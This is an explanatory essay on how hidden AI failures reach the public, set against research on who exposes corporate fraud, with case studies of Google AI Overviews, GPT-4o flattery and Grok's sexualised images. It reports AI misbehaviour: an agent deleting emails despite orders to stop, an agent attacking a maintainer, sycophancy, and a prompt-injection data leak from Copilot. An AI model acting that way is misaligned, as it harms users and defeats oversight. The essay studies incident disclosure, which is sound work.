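# How AI system failures have come to light, compared with how corporate harms were exposed

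## What has to happen before a hidden failure becomes public

An AI incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system harms someone or nearly does. Examples include a chatbot encouraging a user to self-harm, a driver-assistance system steering a car into a barrier, and scoring software wrongly stopping a family's benefits. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) counts 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 in three public catalogues, but these draw mostly on news reports, and the number of unrecorded incidents is unknown.

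Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include near misses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, and the European Union's AI Act count only harm that has actually happened (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The AI Incident Database, one of the best-known catalogues, also includes near misses. The broader definition is more useful here because a near miss can expose the same defect as an injury.

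The law does little to make incidents public. Under the EU AI Act, companies must report serious incidents to the authorities within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, but no rule requires the authorities to publish these reports. California's law on the most advanced models doesn't require public disclosure either. The public therefore learns of most failures in other ways, and a failure has to pass through several stages before that can happen.

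### Detection, attribution and reporting

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and its entry in an incident database. The harm must be detectable. Someone must recognise it as an AI failure and make a record that survives, and that record must reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definitions. The last two filters apply only to databases, so three stages are enough to describe how a failure reaches the public: detection, attribution and reporting (which includes making a record).

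Harms go unnoticed more often than one might expect. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, the sociologists of law Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) divided the path from injury to legal dispute into naming (seeing an experience as an injury), blaming (holding someone responsible for it) and claiming (asking them for a remedy). They wrote that most cases drop out early. For example, shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became grounds for compensation only when they stopped taking this for granted.

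Slow harm from AI systems is also hard to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot, or subtle persuasion by one, rarely produces a distinct event that anyone could report. Automated monitoring helps only partly. In generative-AI cloud services, people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3 percent of incidents (Yan and colleagues, 2025, cited by Sidhu and colleagues).

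AI systems probably differ most from older products in how hard it is for people to identify what harmed them. A driver whose brakes fail knows that the car is at fault, but a claimant whose benefits stop may never learn that software had a part in the decision. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents in which 93 percent had heard of driverless cars, but only 18 percent knew that AI is used in welfare assessments. Two thirds said they had encountered some AI-related harm at least a few times, most often false information, financial fraud or deepfakes. The survey could count only harms that people connected with AI, so it would have missed any they put down to bad luck or a careless official.

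In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) ask editors to consider, in doubtful cases, whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. If it would, the case is not an AI incident. The system need not be the only cause, or even the main one. It would help anyone planning to approach a journalist or a regulator to answer this question first.

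Reporting needs someone willing to speak and someone able to publish. In the 1,331 cases involving children, every account came through a third party, such as a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, rather than directly from a child. Companies seldom tell their investors about incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported 33 of them there, or 1.7 percent.

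The share of failures that become public is the product of the shares that get through each of the three stages. Suppose a city's benefits software wrongly cuts the payments of 800 people. Half of them notice the mistake (400), half of those find out that software made the decision (200), and half of those get their story to someone who publishes it (100). Only one in eight cases is published, even though half get through each stage. If only one person in ten notices the mistake and the other stages stay the same, the number of published cases falls to 20.

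Now suppose a shop's chatbot insults 200 customers. Insults are easy to notice and to trace to the chatbot, so assume nine in ten cases pass each stage. About 146 reach the public (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 200). Anyone comparing published cases would judge the chatbot the worse of the two systems, though the benefits software harmed four times as many people.

One published case may be enough to make the failure known. If each case has an independent one-in-eight chance of being published, ten cases give a 74 percent chance that at least one will be (1 − (7/8)¹⁰). Assuming independence probably overstates the chance, though. If the city never discloses that it uses the software, all 800 cases may fail at attribution together.

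Measuring how many harms drop out at each stage before disclosure requires an independent count of the harm, which is rare. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, inspectors at the US health department took harm they had already found among Medicare patients and checked whether the hospitals' own systems had caught it. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the numbers. Of 266 events, the hospitals had missed 49 percent, and the inspectors could not tell for another 16 percent. In nearly half of the missed events, staff had seen what happened but did not consider it harm. Of the remaining 94 events, which the hospitals had recorded, federal or state rules required them to report 15, and they reported five.

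About 12 percent of reportable events reached an authority, assuming hospitals caught them at the same rate as other events. That is close to the one in eight in the invented case, even though hospitals have trained staff, patient records and a legal duty to report. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for AI systems.

### Model behaviour and company knowledge

Both model behaviour (what an AI system outputs or does) and company knowledge (what people at the company knew, decided or ignored) can stay hidden. A failure may expose the model's behaviour without revealing what the company knew. Similarly, a doctor could find asbestosis in a shipyard worker's lungs without learning what the asbestos manufacturer had known.

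Anyone with an account can often observe a model's behaviour by asking a question, saving the answer, and repeating the question. Specialists call this black-box access because the tester sees only the inputs and outputs. Developers update their models without notice, however, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, warn that a silent update can make a failure impossible to reproduce. Testers should therefore save the full exchange immediately, with the time and any version number the product displays. Some systems offer no public access. A claimant cannot query the benefits software, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders know particularly little about models that companies use only in-house.

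What a company knew about a failure is recorded in test reports, internal messages and meeting notes, or remembered by staff. A chatbot will answer a user who asks what its maker knew, but that answer is not evidence. For the information to become public, someone has to hand over the documents or talk, either voluntarily or under legal compulsion.

Logs record a system's behaviour, but the company holds them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what public incident reports usually lack: the exact prompts, the system's activity logs, the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer, and a record of recent changes to the model. When researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data, the public advisories described what could happen but omitted the material that would show why the assistant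 complied. Logs also expire. At the time of that paper, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. A complainant who waits a few months may find that the best evidence has been deleted.

The weights and activations lie deeper still, and outsiders seldom have either. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. They stay the same across users until the developer changes the model. Activations are the temporary values the model computes while processing a particular input, and operators rarely save them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to model internals as "highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. Open-weight models are the exception because their developers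 publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and inspect its activations.

A company can have a model's weights and still not know why the model failed, a distinction that accounts of AI failures easily miss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn", and nobody can read weights the way they would read a memo. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company had complete access to the model but could offer only a hypothesis about the cause. A company can still know from complaints or its own tests that a failure is happening, even if it doesn't understand the mechanism, and blame usually depends on those complaints and tests.

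Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which the evidence is scattered across organizations. A financial firm deploys another company's AI assistant, which begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs and the instructions it gave the assistant, but cannot look inside the model. The model's developer can check whether someone tampered with the training data. Unless the firm and the developer cooperate, an outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs and reaches its conclusions with much less confidence.

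### The channels and the five tests

Hidden failures reach the public through several channels. Users post screenshots. Journalists test products for a story, and independent auditors test them systematically, with a stated method and sample. Developers also publish accounts. A system card describes how a model behaved in tests before release, and a postmortem sets out the timeline, cause and remedy of a failure. Employees blow the whistle or leak documents, and some laws and company schemes pay people who come forward. Lawsuits can force the parties to hand over documents and give sworn answers during discovery. Regulators, public inquiries and legislative hearings can also compel evidence. All of these channels have older counterparts in the exposure of corporate harms, and researchers have counted who brought corporate fraud cases to light.

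A channel may do one part of the job well and another badly. Every later section therefore applies the same five tests.

1. Did the channel surface the failure first? Surfacing means the first public report. A channel that only follows up what others have published will not find the next hidden failure.
2. Did it establish the failure as fact? Early reports can be wrong, and publication settles nothing. Atherton and McGregor tell their editors that the AI Incident Database records allegations and does not rule on every factual claim.
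3. Did it show how common the failure was? One bad answer in ten calls for a different response from one in ten million.
4. Did it show what the company knew? An honest mistake and a risk that managers chose to run can look identical from outside, and legal liability often depends on the difference.
5. Did it lead to a change? Publicity repairs nothing by itself, and neither does an internal record. Of 48 harm events that the hospitals had caught and for which the inspectors had enough information, the hospitals investigated 17 and made improvements after 11.

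The third test is the easiest to get wrong, because a count of published cases can be mistaken for an answer to it. A channel passes only if it also supplies a denominator for those cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm in American users, or failed to discourage it, and found two for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They then estimated the underlying numbers, largely by extending OpenAI's published figures to all chatbots. By their estimates, conversations in which users sought support over such thoughts rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. On these rough figures, total harm grew but the share of bad responses fell from 60 percent to about 33 percent, so the rise in published cases did not mean that chatbots had become more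 likely to respond badly.

The fifth test raises the problem of deciding what caused a change. In early 2021 a court approved Meta's $650 million settlement of a privacy case in Illinois, and that November the company switched off face recognition on Facebook. Allmendinger and colleagues count the shutdown among the changes that followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press. The timing is consistent with this, but timing alone cannot show which of several pressures led a company to act, or whether it would have acted anyway. Better evidence is an order that names the change or an internal document that gives the reason for it, though the internal document is again knowledge held by the company.

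## Who has exposed corporate wrongdoing, in numbers

Fraud is the kind of hidden corporate wrongdoing with the best count of who exposed it. A company that commits fraud misleads investors about something its managers know, so the count mostly concerns how company knowledge becomes public. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009 manuscript, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to whoever first revealed each one.

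### How the study assigned credit

The study started with 2,171 securities class actions, suits that lawyers bring on behalf of everyone who bought a company's shares in a given period. Law firms file these suits almost automatically when a share price drops, so a serious fraud at a large company would rarely be missing from the list. Keeping only US companies with at least $750 million in assets left 501. Because many of the suits have little merit, the study then dropped those that judges had dismissed and those that settled for less than $3 million. It also dropped cases about the conduct of outsiders such as investment banks, which left 230. Finally, it removed 14 cases in which managers could not have known of the coming trouble when they made their optimistic statements.

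None of the 216 cases reached a verdict, and the companies that settled almost never admitted wrongdoing. The study therefore provides evidence on the first of the five tests (who surfaced the failure) but little on the second (who established it as fact).

For each case, the authors read about 800 news articles, looking for "the initial force that starts the landslide". They credited a newspaper only if its reporters had dug up the story themselves. If the article attributed the information to someone else, even an anonymous employee, they credited that source. Their findings sometimes differ from popular memory. Sherron Watkins became famous as the whistleblower at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, but the authors credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, because the scandal was already under way when Watkins's information came out.

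Judgements like this could easily be wrong, so at least two people coded each case independently, and the researchers coded all of them again a year later. They also found that share prices fell by about 20 percent on average in the two days around the date they had picked, with little sign of a fall before it. This suggests that they had usually identified when investors learned the news.

Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so they have good reasons to spread bad news about a company, but they have no reason to put their names to it. The study therefore treated them separately, crediting them with a revelation if bets against the company had risen far above their usual level in the three months before it.

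The company itself disclosed the fraud in 64 of the 216 cases, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table shows who revealed the other 152, using Dyck and colleagues' counts after the adjustment for short sellers. The last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger settlements and fines.

| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by penalties |
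|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients and competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
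| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

The SEC, which regulates US financial markets, and auditors, who check company accounts, together revealed about one case in six. Industry regulators, such as the agencies for drugs or aviation, revealed twice as many as the SEC, although financial fraud is not their job. Of the 152 cases that someone other than management revealed, employees revealed the most, at 17 percent, which is 12 percent of all 216 cases.

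Older figures still circulate. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), a working paper, gave 19 percent for employees, 16 for industry regulators, 14 each for the media and auditors, and 6 for the SEC. That version used 230 cases, according to *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007), a summary by NBER, which issued the paper. The later removal of 14 cases therefore explains part of the difference. The test for hidden short sellers also changed, and the table's figures are sensitive to it. The test moved 17 cases to short sellers, including ten that had been counted as disclosed by the companies themselves. This raised the number of outside revelations from 142 to 152, so the employees' share fell from 18.3 to 17.1 percent although their count stayed at 26.

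### Access and incentives

Shareholders and law firms revealed five cases each, and lenders revealed none. Three established theories had predicted a different result. Lawyers expected auditors and the SEC to find fraud because the law gives them that role. Others expected law firms to find it, since those firms earn large fees from successful suits. Finance scholars expected investors and the people who work for them to keep watch, because investors bear the losses.

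Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern by how hard it is to learn of a fraud and what a person stands to gain or lose by revealing it. An employee may come across a fraud during ordinary work, while a short seller has to search through financial reports without knowing whether there is anything to find.

To test this, the study compared the ten groups in the table across the 152 cases and estimated which characteristics made a group more likely to be the one that exposed the fraud. A financial reward for exposure raised the probability by 23 percentage points, and a possible career benefit raised it by 11.5. Groups without inside access were 15 points less likely to reveal a fraud. The effect of access disappeared when the cases were weighted by penalties, perhaps because a big enough fraud makes a difficult search worthwhile for outsiders. These estimates are rough because the study assigned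 each characteristic to a whole group, so every auditor counts as having inside access and no journalist does.

The treatment of people who spoke up supports the explanation. Auditors have access and a professional duty, but half of those who revealed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 percent when someone else revealed it. Auditors who revealed a fraud also did not win noticeably more new business.

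Employees who exposed fraud fared worse. More than a third concealed their names, and 82 percent of those whose names became known reported that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. The prospect of money seems to offset some of this risk. In health care, where an employee who exposes fraud against the government can claim part of the recovered money, employees revealed 41 percent of frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

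Of these three groups, journalists have the least access to information but the best career prospects. Within a year of breaking a fraud story, 18 percent had been promoted and none had been demoted. Among colleagues in similar posts, 10 percent had been promoted and 12 percent demoted. The comparison is fragile because only 17 journalists had broken such stories. The benefit also depends on the company being well known, which would explain why the media's share of exposed frauds nearly doubles when large frauds are given more weight. Almost all the newspaper cases came from the *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times*.

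The pattern shifted after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 in response to Enron and other scandals. Auditors' share of outside revelations rose from 6 to 24 percent. The act had made them answerable to independent directors rather than to management, and the fall of Enron's auditor had shown the danger of staying silent. The act also protected employees from dismissal for reporting fraud, yet their share fell from 18 to 13 percent. Several reforms arrived at once, so nobody can isolate the effect of each, and a falling share doesn't necessarily mean that fewer employees came forward. Still, there is no sign that legal protection alone brought out more of them. Employees who kept their jobs could still damage their careers, and the protection didn't help if the company went bankrupt.

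The study probably understates the role of employees, because it credited the newspaper when an insider secretly tipped off a reporter and the article gave no sign of it.

### How much fraud nobody finds

To estimate how many frauds stay hidden, a researcher needs a group of companies that came under unusually close scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. The fall of Arthur Andersen created such a group. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms and audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including Enron. After Enron collapsed, all of Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who were anxious not to inherit a hidden fraud. Journalists, investors and short sellers also searched these companies for frauds like Enron's.

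Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, start from a simple identity:

share of companies committing fraud = share caught committing fraud ÷ chance that a fraud is caught

Only detected fraud can be observed. The estimate of how often fraud is caught therefore assumes that fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients. The chance that a fraud comes to light in normal conditions is then the rate of revealed fraud at other companies divided by the rate at former Andersen clients.

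The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Corrections of past accounts, excluding clerical errors, were the most numerous. The published ratio and total imply that about 51 former Andersen clients (14.4 percent) had to make them, compared with 117 of the other companies (4.9 percent). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34, so about one problem in three would have come to light without the extra attention that former Andersen clients received. The ratio was 0.29 for frauds that auditors detected, 0.47 for securities class actions, and 0.52 for SEC enforcement cases.

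The preferred estimate of the chance of detection is 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 to 45. It combines the first two measures, because new auditors were best placed to find accounting problems. On average, class actions had exposed fraud at 3.4 percent of large companies in a given year. Dividing that share by 0.33 gives an estimate that about 10 percent of large companies were committing fraud each year, with a range of 7 to 14.

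If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, the second assumption fails, and the true chance of detection is lower still. The first assumption is more vulnerable, because if Andersen had been a lax auditor with more dishonest clients, their extra fraud would look like better detection. The paper compares the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and finds no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. It repeats the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special attention had faded, and finds no statistically significant difference between the groups.

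The estimate is good evidence that most fraud goes undetected, but the exact fraction is less certain. The sample included only 21 auditor-detected frauds, about seven of them at former Andersen clients. The 10 percent figure also applies a detection rate for accounting problems to a broader class of fraud. Using the class actions' own ratio of 0.47 would give about 7 percent. An earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), estimated that one quarter of frauds were detected and that one company in seven had committed fraud.

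### Fraud against employers

Tips expose more fraud inside organizations than any other method of detection. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Occupational fraud means misusing an employer's resources for personal gain, for example through false invoices or bribes from suppliers. The median loss was $104,000, far smaller than in the cases that reach a securities court.

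Tips exposed 43 percent of these frauds. Internal audit came next with 15 percent, followed by management review with 13 percent. External auditors found at most 3 percent. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and vendors 11 percent, so employees' tips exposed roughly 24 percent of all the frauds and customers' tips about 9 percent.

Organizations with a formal reporting channel found fraud after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. The channel may explain part of the gap, but organizations that set one up probably differ in other ways too.

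The organizations did not make most of these discoveries public. After the discovery, someone alerted the media in 1 percent of cases. Among organizations that did not refer the matter to law enforcement, 35 percent gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. The 43 percent figure therefore measures detection, not the share of scandals that whistleblowers bring to the public. The survey also includes only cases that ACFE members chose to submit, which ACFE acknowledges do not represent all occupational fraud.

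### Harms other than fraud

The victims in both sets of data are investors and employers, and the work on large companies is entirely American. No similar count seems to exist for product-safety or environmental cases. A few such cases appear among the 216 frauds, because a company can break securities law by hiding another kind of legal violation from its shareholders. Dyck and colleagues report such an omission in 35 percent of the cases in their original study. At Northeast Utilities, an employee encountered management misconduct while trying to maintain safety standards. But a safety problem enters the data only if exposing it hurt shareholders badly enough to produce a substantial lawsuit.

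Physical harm leaves evidence outside the company, in patients, rivers and exhaust fumes, where doctors and scientists can find it without the company's permission. Outsiders can't test a company's accounts this way, so outside testing probably plays a larger part in exposing physical harm than accounting fraud. It did when researchers measured the emissions of Volkswagen's diesel cars. Employees and documents are probably still just as important for showing what the company knew, as they were with tobacco. These are guesses based on famous cases, which are a poor sample.

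### What the baseline predicts for AI

If access and incentives work the same way for AI as for corporate fraud, who exposes a failure should depend on whether it is visible in a model's behaviour or known only inside the company. Users of a public chatbot come across its failures in ordinary use, much as employees come across fraud, so they will probably reveal a far larger share than the 4.6 percent of frauds that clients and competitors revealed. The public will probably reveal few failures in software it cannot query, such as a system that scores benefit claims, because the people with access are caseworkers, officials and the vendor's engineers.

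Employees should be the main source for what a company knew, but the fraud data suggest that few will speak up, many of those who do will hide their names, and protection from dismissal will do little to change this.

Journalists will probably concentrate on the best-known developers, because stories about them are the ones that help a journalist's career. A dangerous chatbot from a famous company would then come to light sooner than an equally harmful product from an obscure vendor.

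Official overseers will probably reveal only a minority of AI failures. Financial auditors have a legal right to see a company's books every year, yet they revealed only about one in ten of the frauds exposed by outsiders. AI auditors often need the developer's consent to see anything beyond the public product, so their share could well be smaller, at least for failures that users cannot observe. Short sellers and analysts, who together revealed 28 percent of the frauds, have little reason to look unless the company's shares trade publicly and the failure would move the price. Most AI incidents probably would not move it, since companies report few of them to investors.

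The estimate that two thirds of frauds go undetected is based on companies that publish audited accounts. AI systems have no form of inspection as well established as auditing, so the undetected share of their failures may be higher. The Andersen method could estimate that share if one vendor's customers came under sudden scrutiny. Suppose a government made every agency that used a particular vendor's benefits software recheck its decisions, and 30 percent of them found serious errors. If only 10 percent of agencies using other vendors' software had found such errors in the same period, the chance of detection under normal conditions would be about one in three, provided that the other software was equally faulty.

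## Users who notice and record a failure

People who use a chatbot every day see far more of its output than any tester does, so they are often the first to notice a failure. Most publish it as a screenshot, which is easy to share but also easy to fake, and usually leaves out the conversation before the strange reply. A user who wants others to believe the report needs to record more than a screenshot, preferably straight away.

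### Turning an observation into evidence

Six steps deal with the doubts that a journalist, a regulator or the company is likely to raise.

1. Save the whole conversation, because an earlier message may have asked for exactly the reply that looks so bad. In January 2026 news outlets reported that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had apologised for making a sexualised image of two young girls. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) points out that a user had asked Grok for "a heartfelt apology note". Another request, for "a defiant non-apology", produced the opposite.
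2. Write down the date, the time, the exact product and any version number. Besides silent updates, this guards against confusion between products with the same name. Grok, for example, answers through a public account on the social network X, an app and a website, and a fix to one may not reach the others.
3. Create a share link if the product offers one. The link opens a copy of the conversation on the company's own site, and Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, rate such links above screenshots because users cannot doctor them. Keep a separate copy too, since the company controls the page.
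4. Try to reproduce the failure in a new conversation, ask someone else to try, and count both the attempts and the failures. This guards against a fluke. Models vary their answers, so one unsuccessful attempt means little. If a model fails on 10 percent of tries, five tries will miss the failure 59 percent of the time, and twenty tries will miss it 12 percent of the time.
5. Rule out forgery and hidden instructions. Anyone can edit the text of a web page before taking a screenshot, so a screen recording or a second person's result helps. A chatbot may also be following saved preferences, memories of past chats or a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that usually don't appear on screen. Switch off what you can and publish the rest.
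6. Notify the developer, but only once the evidence is safe, and keep the message and the reply. A warning may protect other users, and its date can later show when the company learned of the problem.

Sexual images of children are an exception, because making or keeping them is a crime in many countries, even for someone gathering evidence. A user who sees one should report the address of the post to the police or a child-protection hotline and should not try to reproduce the failure.

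### Real and fake answers from Google

On 14 May 2024 Google launched AI Overviews, machine-written summaries above its search results, for everyone in the United States. Users began sharing odd answers about a week later, according to Quartz. The best-known answers recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a small rock a day. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews under fire for giving dangerous and wrong answers* links the glue advice to an eleven-year-old Reddit comment and the rock advice to the satirical site The Onion. It is unclear who posted first, but Digital Trends reproduces a post about the rocks from 23 May by an X account named Tim Onion.

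Google first defended itself by saying that many examples came from uncommon queries and that it had seen others that "were doctored or that we couldn't reproduce" (New York Post, 2024). Reporters reproduced both of the famous answers. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* reports getting the advice to eat rocks, and Lifehacker's staff got the advice to put glue on pizza.

Some of the reported answers were also fake. Google conceded in a blog post of 30 May, *AI Overviews*, that some odd answers were real, but said that others, about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression, had never appeared. Quartz nevertheless reported as fact a viral answer that told a depressed user to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. Google's denial seems to cover that answer, but only Google has the logs that could show whether it appeared.

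Google advised readers to run the searches themselves. By then this was a poor test, because Google had spent the holiday weekend removing bad answers, as Lifehacker noted. Someone who searched and found nothing could not tell whether the reported answer was fake or had been removed. A dated screen recording from the first day would have been much harder to dismiss.

In response to the real screenshots, Google looked for patterns in them and made more than a dozen technical improvements, including better detection of nonsensical questions and limits on satire and forum posts. Almost nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so the answer itself probably did little harm, but it exposed a general weakness in handling satire.

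### The flattery of GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the update that day, and Know Your Meme records that users soon complained about flattery. Nobody seems to have established who complained first. One user wrote that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and Altman agreed and promised a fix, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025).

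The word "lately" suggests the flattery began before this update. Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" in a post that Fortune quotes. Users who had not recorded dates and versions could not help determine which update was responsible.

One Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius. Willison (2025) notes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that the user also shared the prompt, so other people could try it. A more disturbing screenshot showed the model praising someone who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals. When an editor at The Verge entered the same text, the model gave a more measured answer.

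That result doesn't refute the screenshot, because it came from a different account and the model may have answered differently the second time. Some of the flattering replies also drew on what the user had told ChatGPT before, which a stranger's account would lack. VentureBeat mentions another user who only pretended to have paranoid delusions. That conversation is still evidence of how the model behaved, but it isn't evidence that the model harmed anyone who was ill.

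OpenAI acted within days. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It had been monitoring usage data as well as user feedback, so the public posts were not the only pressure to act. Its tests before release had missed the problem.

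### Grok's sexualised images of real people

On 24 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could use Grok to edit images without the consent of the people who had posted them. The Quint searched X for requests to undress people and found that the first recent one to succeed came from an account in Canada on 17 December. By 30 December there were hundreds of requests.

The users who asked Grok for the pictures wanted them, so the complaints came from the women pictured. It is unclear who complained first. PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women's Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) reports that Samantha Smith, a British journalist, shared a screenshot of a request to undress her and asked how this was legal. Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, found nearly naked pictures of herself after posting a photo on New Year's Eve. She protested on X, and copycats asked Grok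 for more explicit ones.

Yukari's account comes from Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026). Reuters reporters also counted 102 requests for Grok to put people in bikinis during ten minutes on 2 January. Grok complied fully with at least 21 and partly with seven more. Most of the requests had disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so a victim who waited until the evening could have lost the evidence.

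Grok posted its images publicly, so outsiders could count them. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days. They used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total were sexualised images of women.

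The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated just over three million sexualised images in total. It also counted images of men and children, which explains part of the gap. Its estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 found in the sample, so sampling error alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low.

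xAI's early response to press reports was "Legacy Media Lies", and Musk posted laughing emojis. X's first official statement, on 3 January, blamed users and announced no fix to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). On 8 January X restricted Grok's image tool there to paying users. On 14 January it said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The app and website still produced nude images the next day, as Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images*, records. Several governments had opened inquiries by then, so users' complaints cannot take all the credit for the restrictions.

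An earlier warning came from an investigative report that showed Grok answering requests such as "remove her clothes" in May 2025, according to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for "nudifying" photos*.

### Searching social media for scheming

Researchers can also collect users' posts systematically. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, looked for scheming, defined as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers do not share. They also included behaviour that met only half of the definition, such as an agent openly ignoring orders.

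The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts made on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, contained a word that suggested scheming or alarm, and included an image or a share link. A cheap language model discarded 94.6 percent of them, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the text in the images and scored the evidence in each post from 0 to 9. Of these posts, 895 scored 5 or more. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

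In one incident, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages and ignored repeated orders to stop. The highest-scoring case involved an agent that had offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking the maintainer. This case has more supporting evidence than most screenshots do, because the maintainer wrote a separate account and the agent's owner published its system prompt, which contained no instruction to do anything like this.

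To keep out fakes and misunderstandings, the researchers instructed the scoring model to mark down jokes, advertising, missing context and anything that an ordinary error would explain equally well. They also had two experts score 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and the model's scores agreed with their joint score at 0.77, so the model's scores are roughly like those of experts. But the experts saw the same screenshots as the model and could be fooled by the same forgeries, and the researchers looked into the background of only some cases.

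The 698 incidents are best treated as leads to investigate. About three quarters of them (516) received a 5, the lowest passing score, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. In several of the published examples, the AI "admitted" its motive when the user confronted it, but Grok's contradictory apologies suggest that such confessions are weak evidence. Deleted files and unauthorised changes to an account are stronger evidence.

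Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. More scheming could explain this, but so could wider use of agents or better reporting. According to Eastern Eye (2026), the centre's observatory has since recorded more than 1,600 loss-of-control incidents in 2026, most of them posted by software developers.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

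Users find failures that testers miss largely because there are so many users. Suppose a chatbot fails once in a million conversations and holds 100 million conversations a day. About 100 users will meet the failure every day. A tester who runs 2,000 prompts has only a 0.2 percent chance of meeting it even once:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002

For a 95 percent chance, the tester would need about three million prompts.

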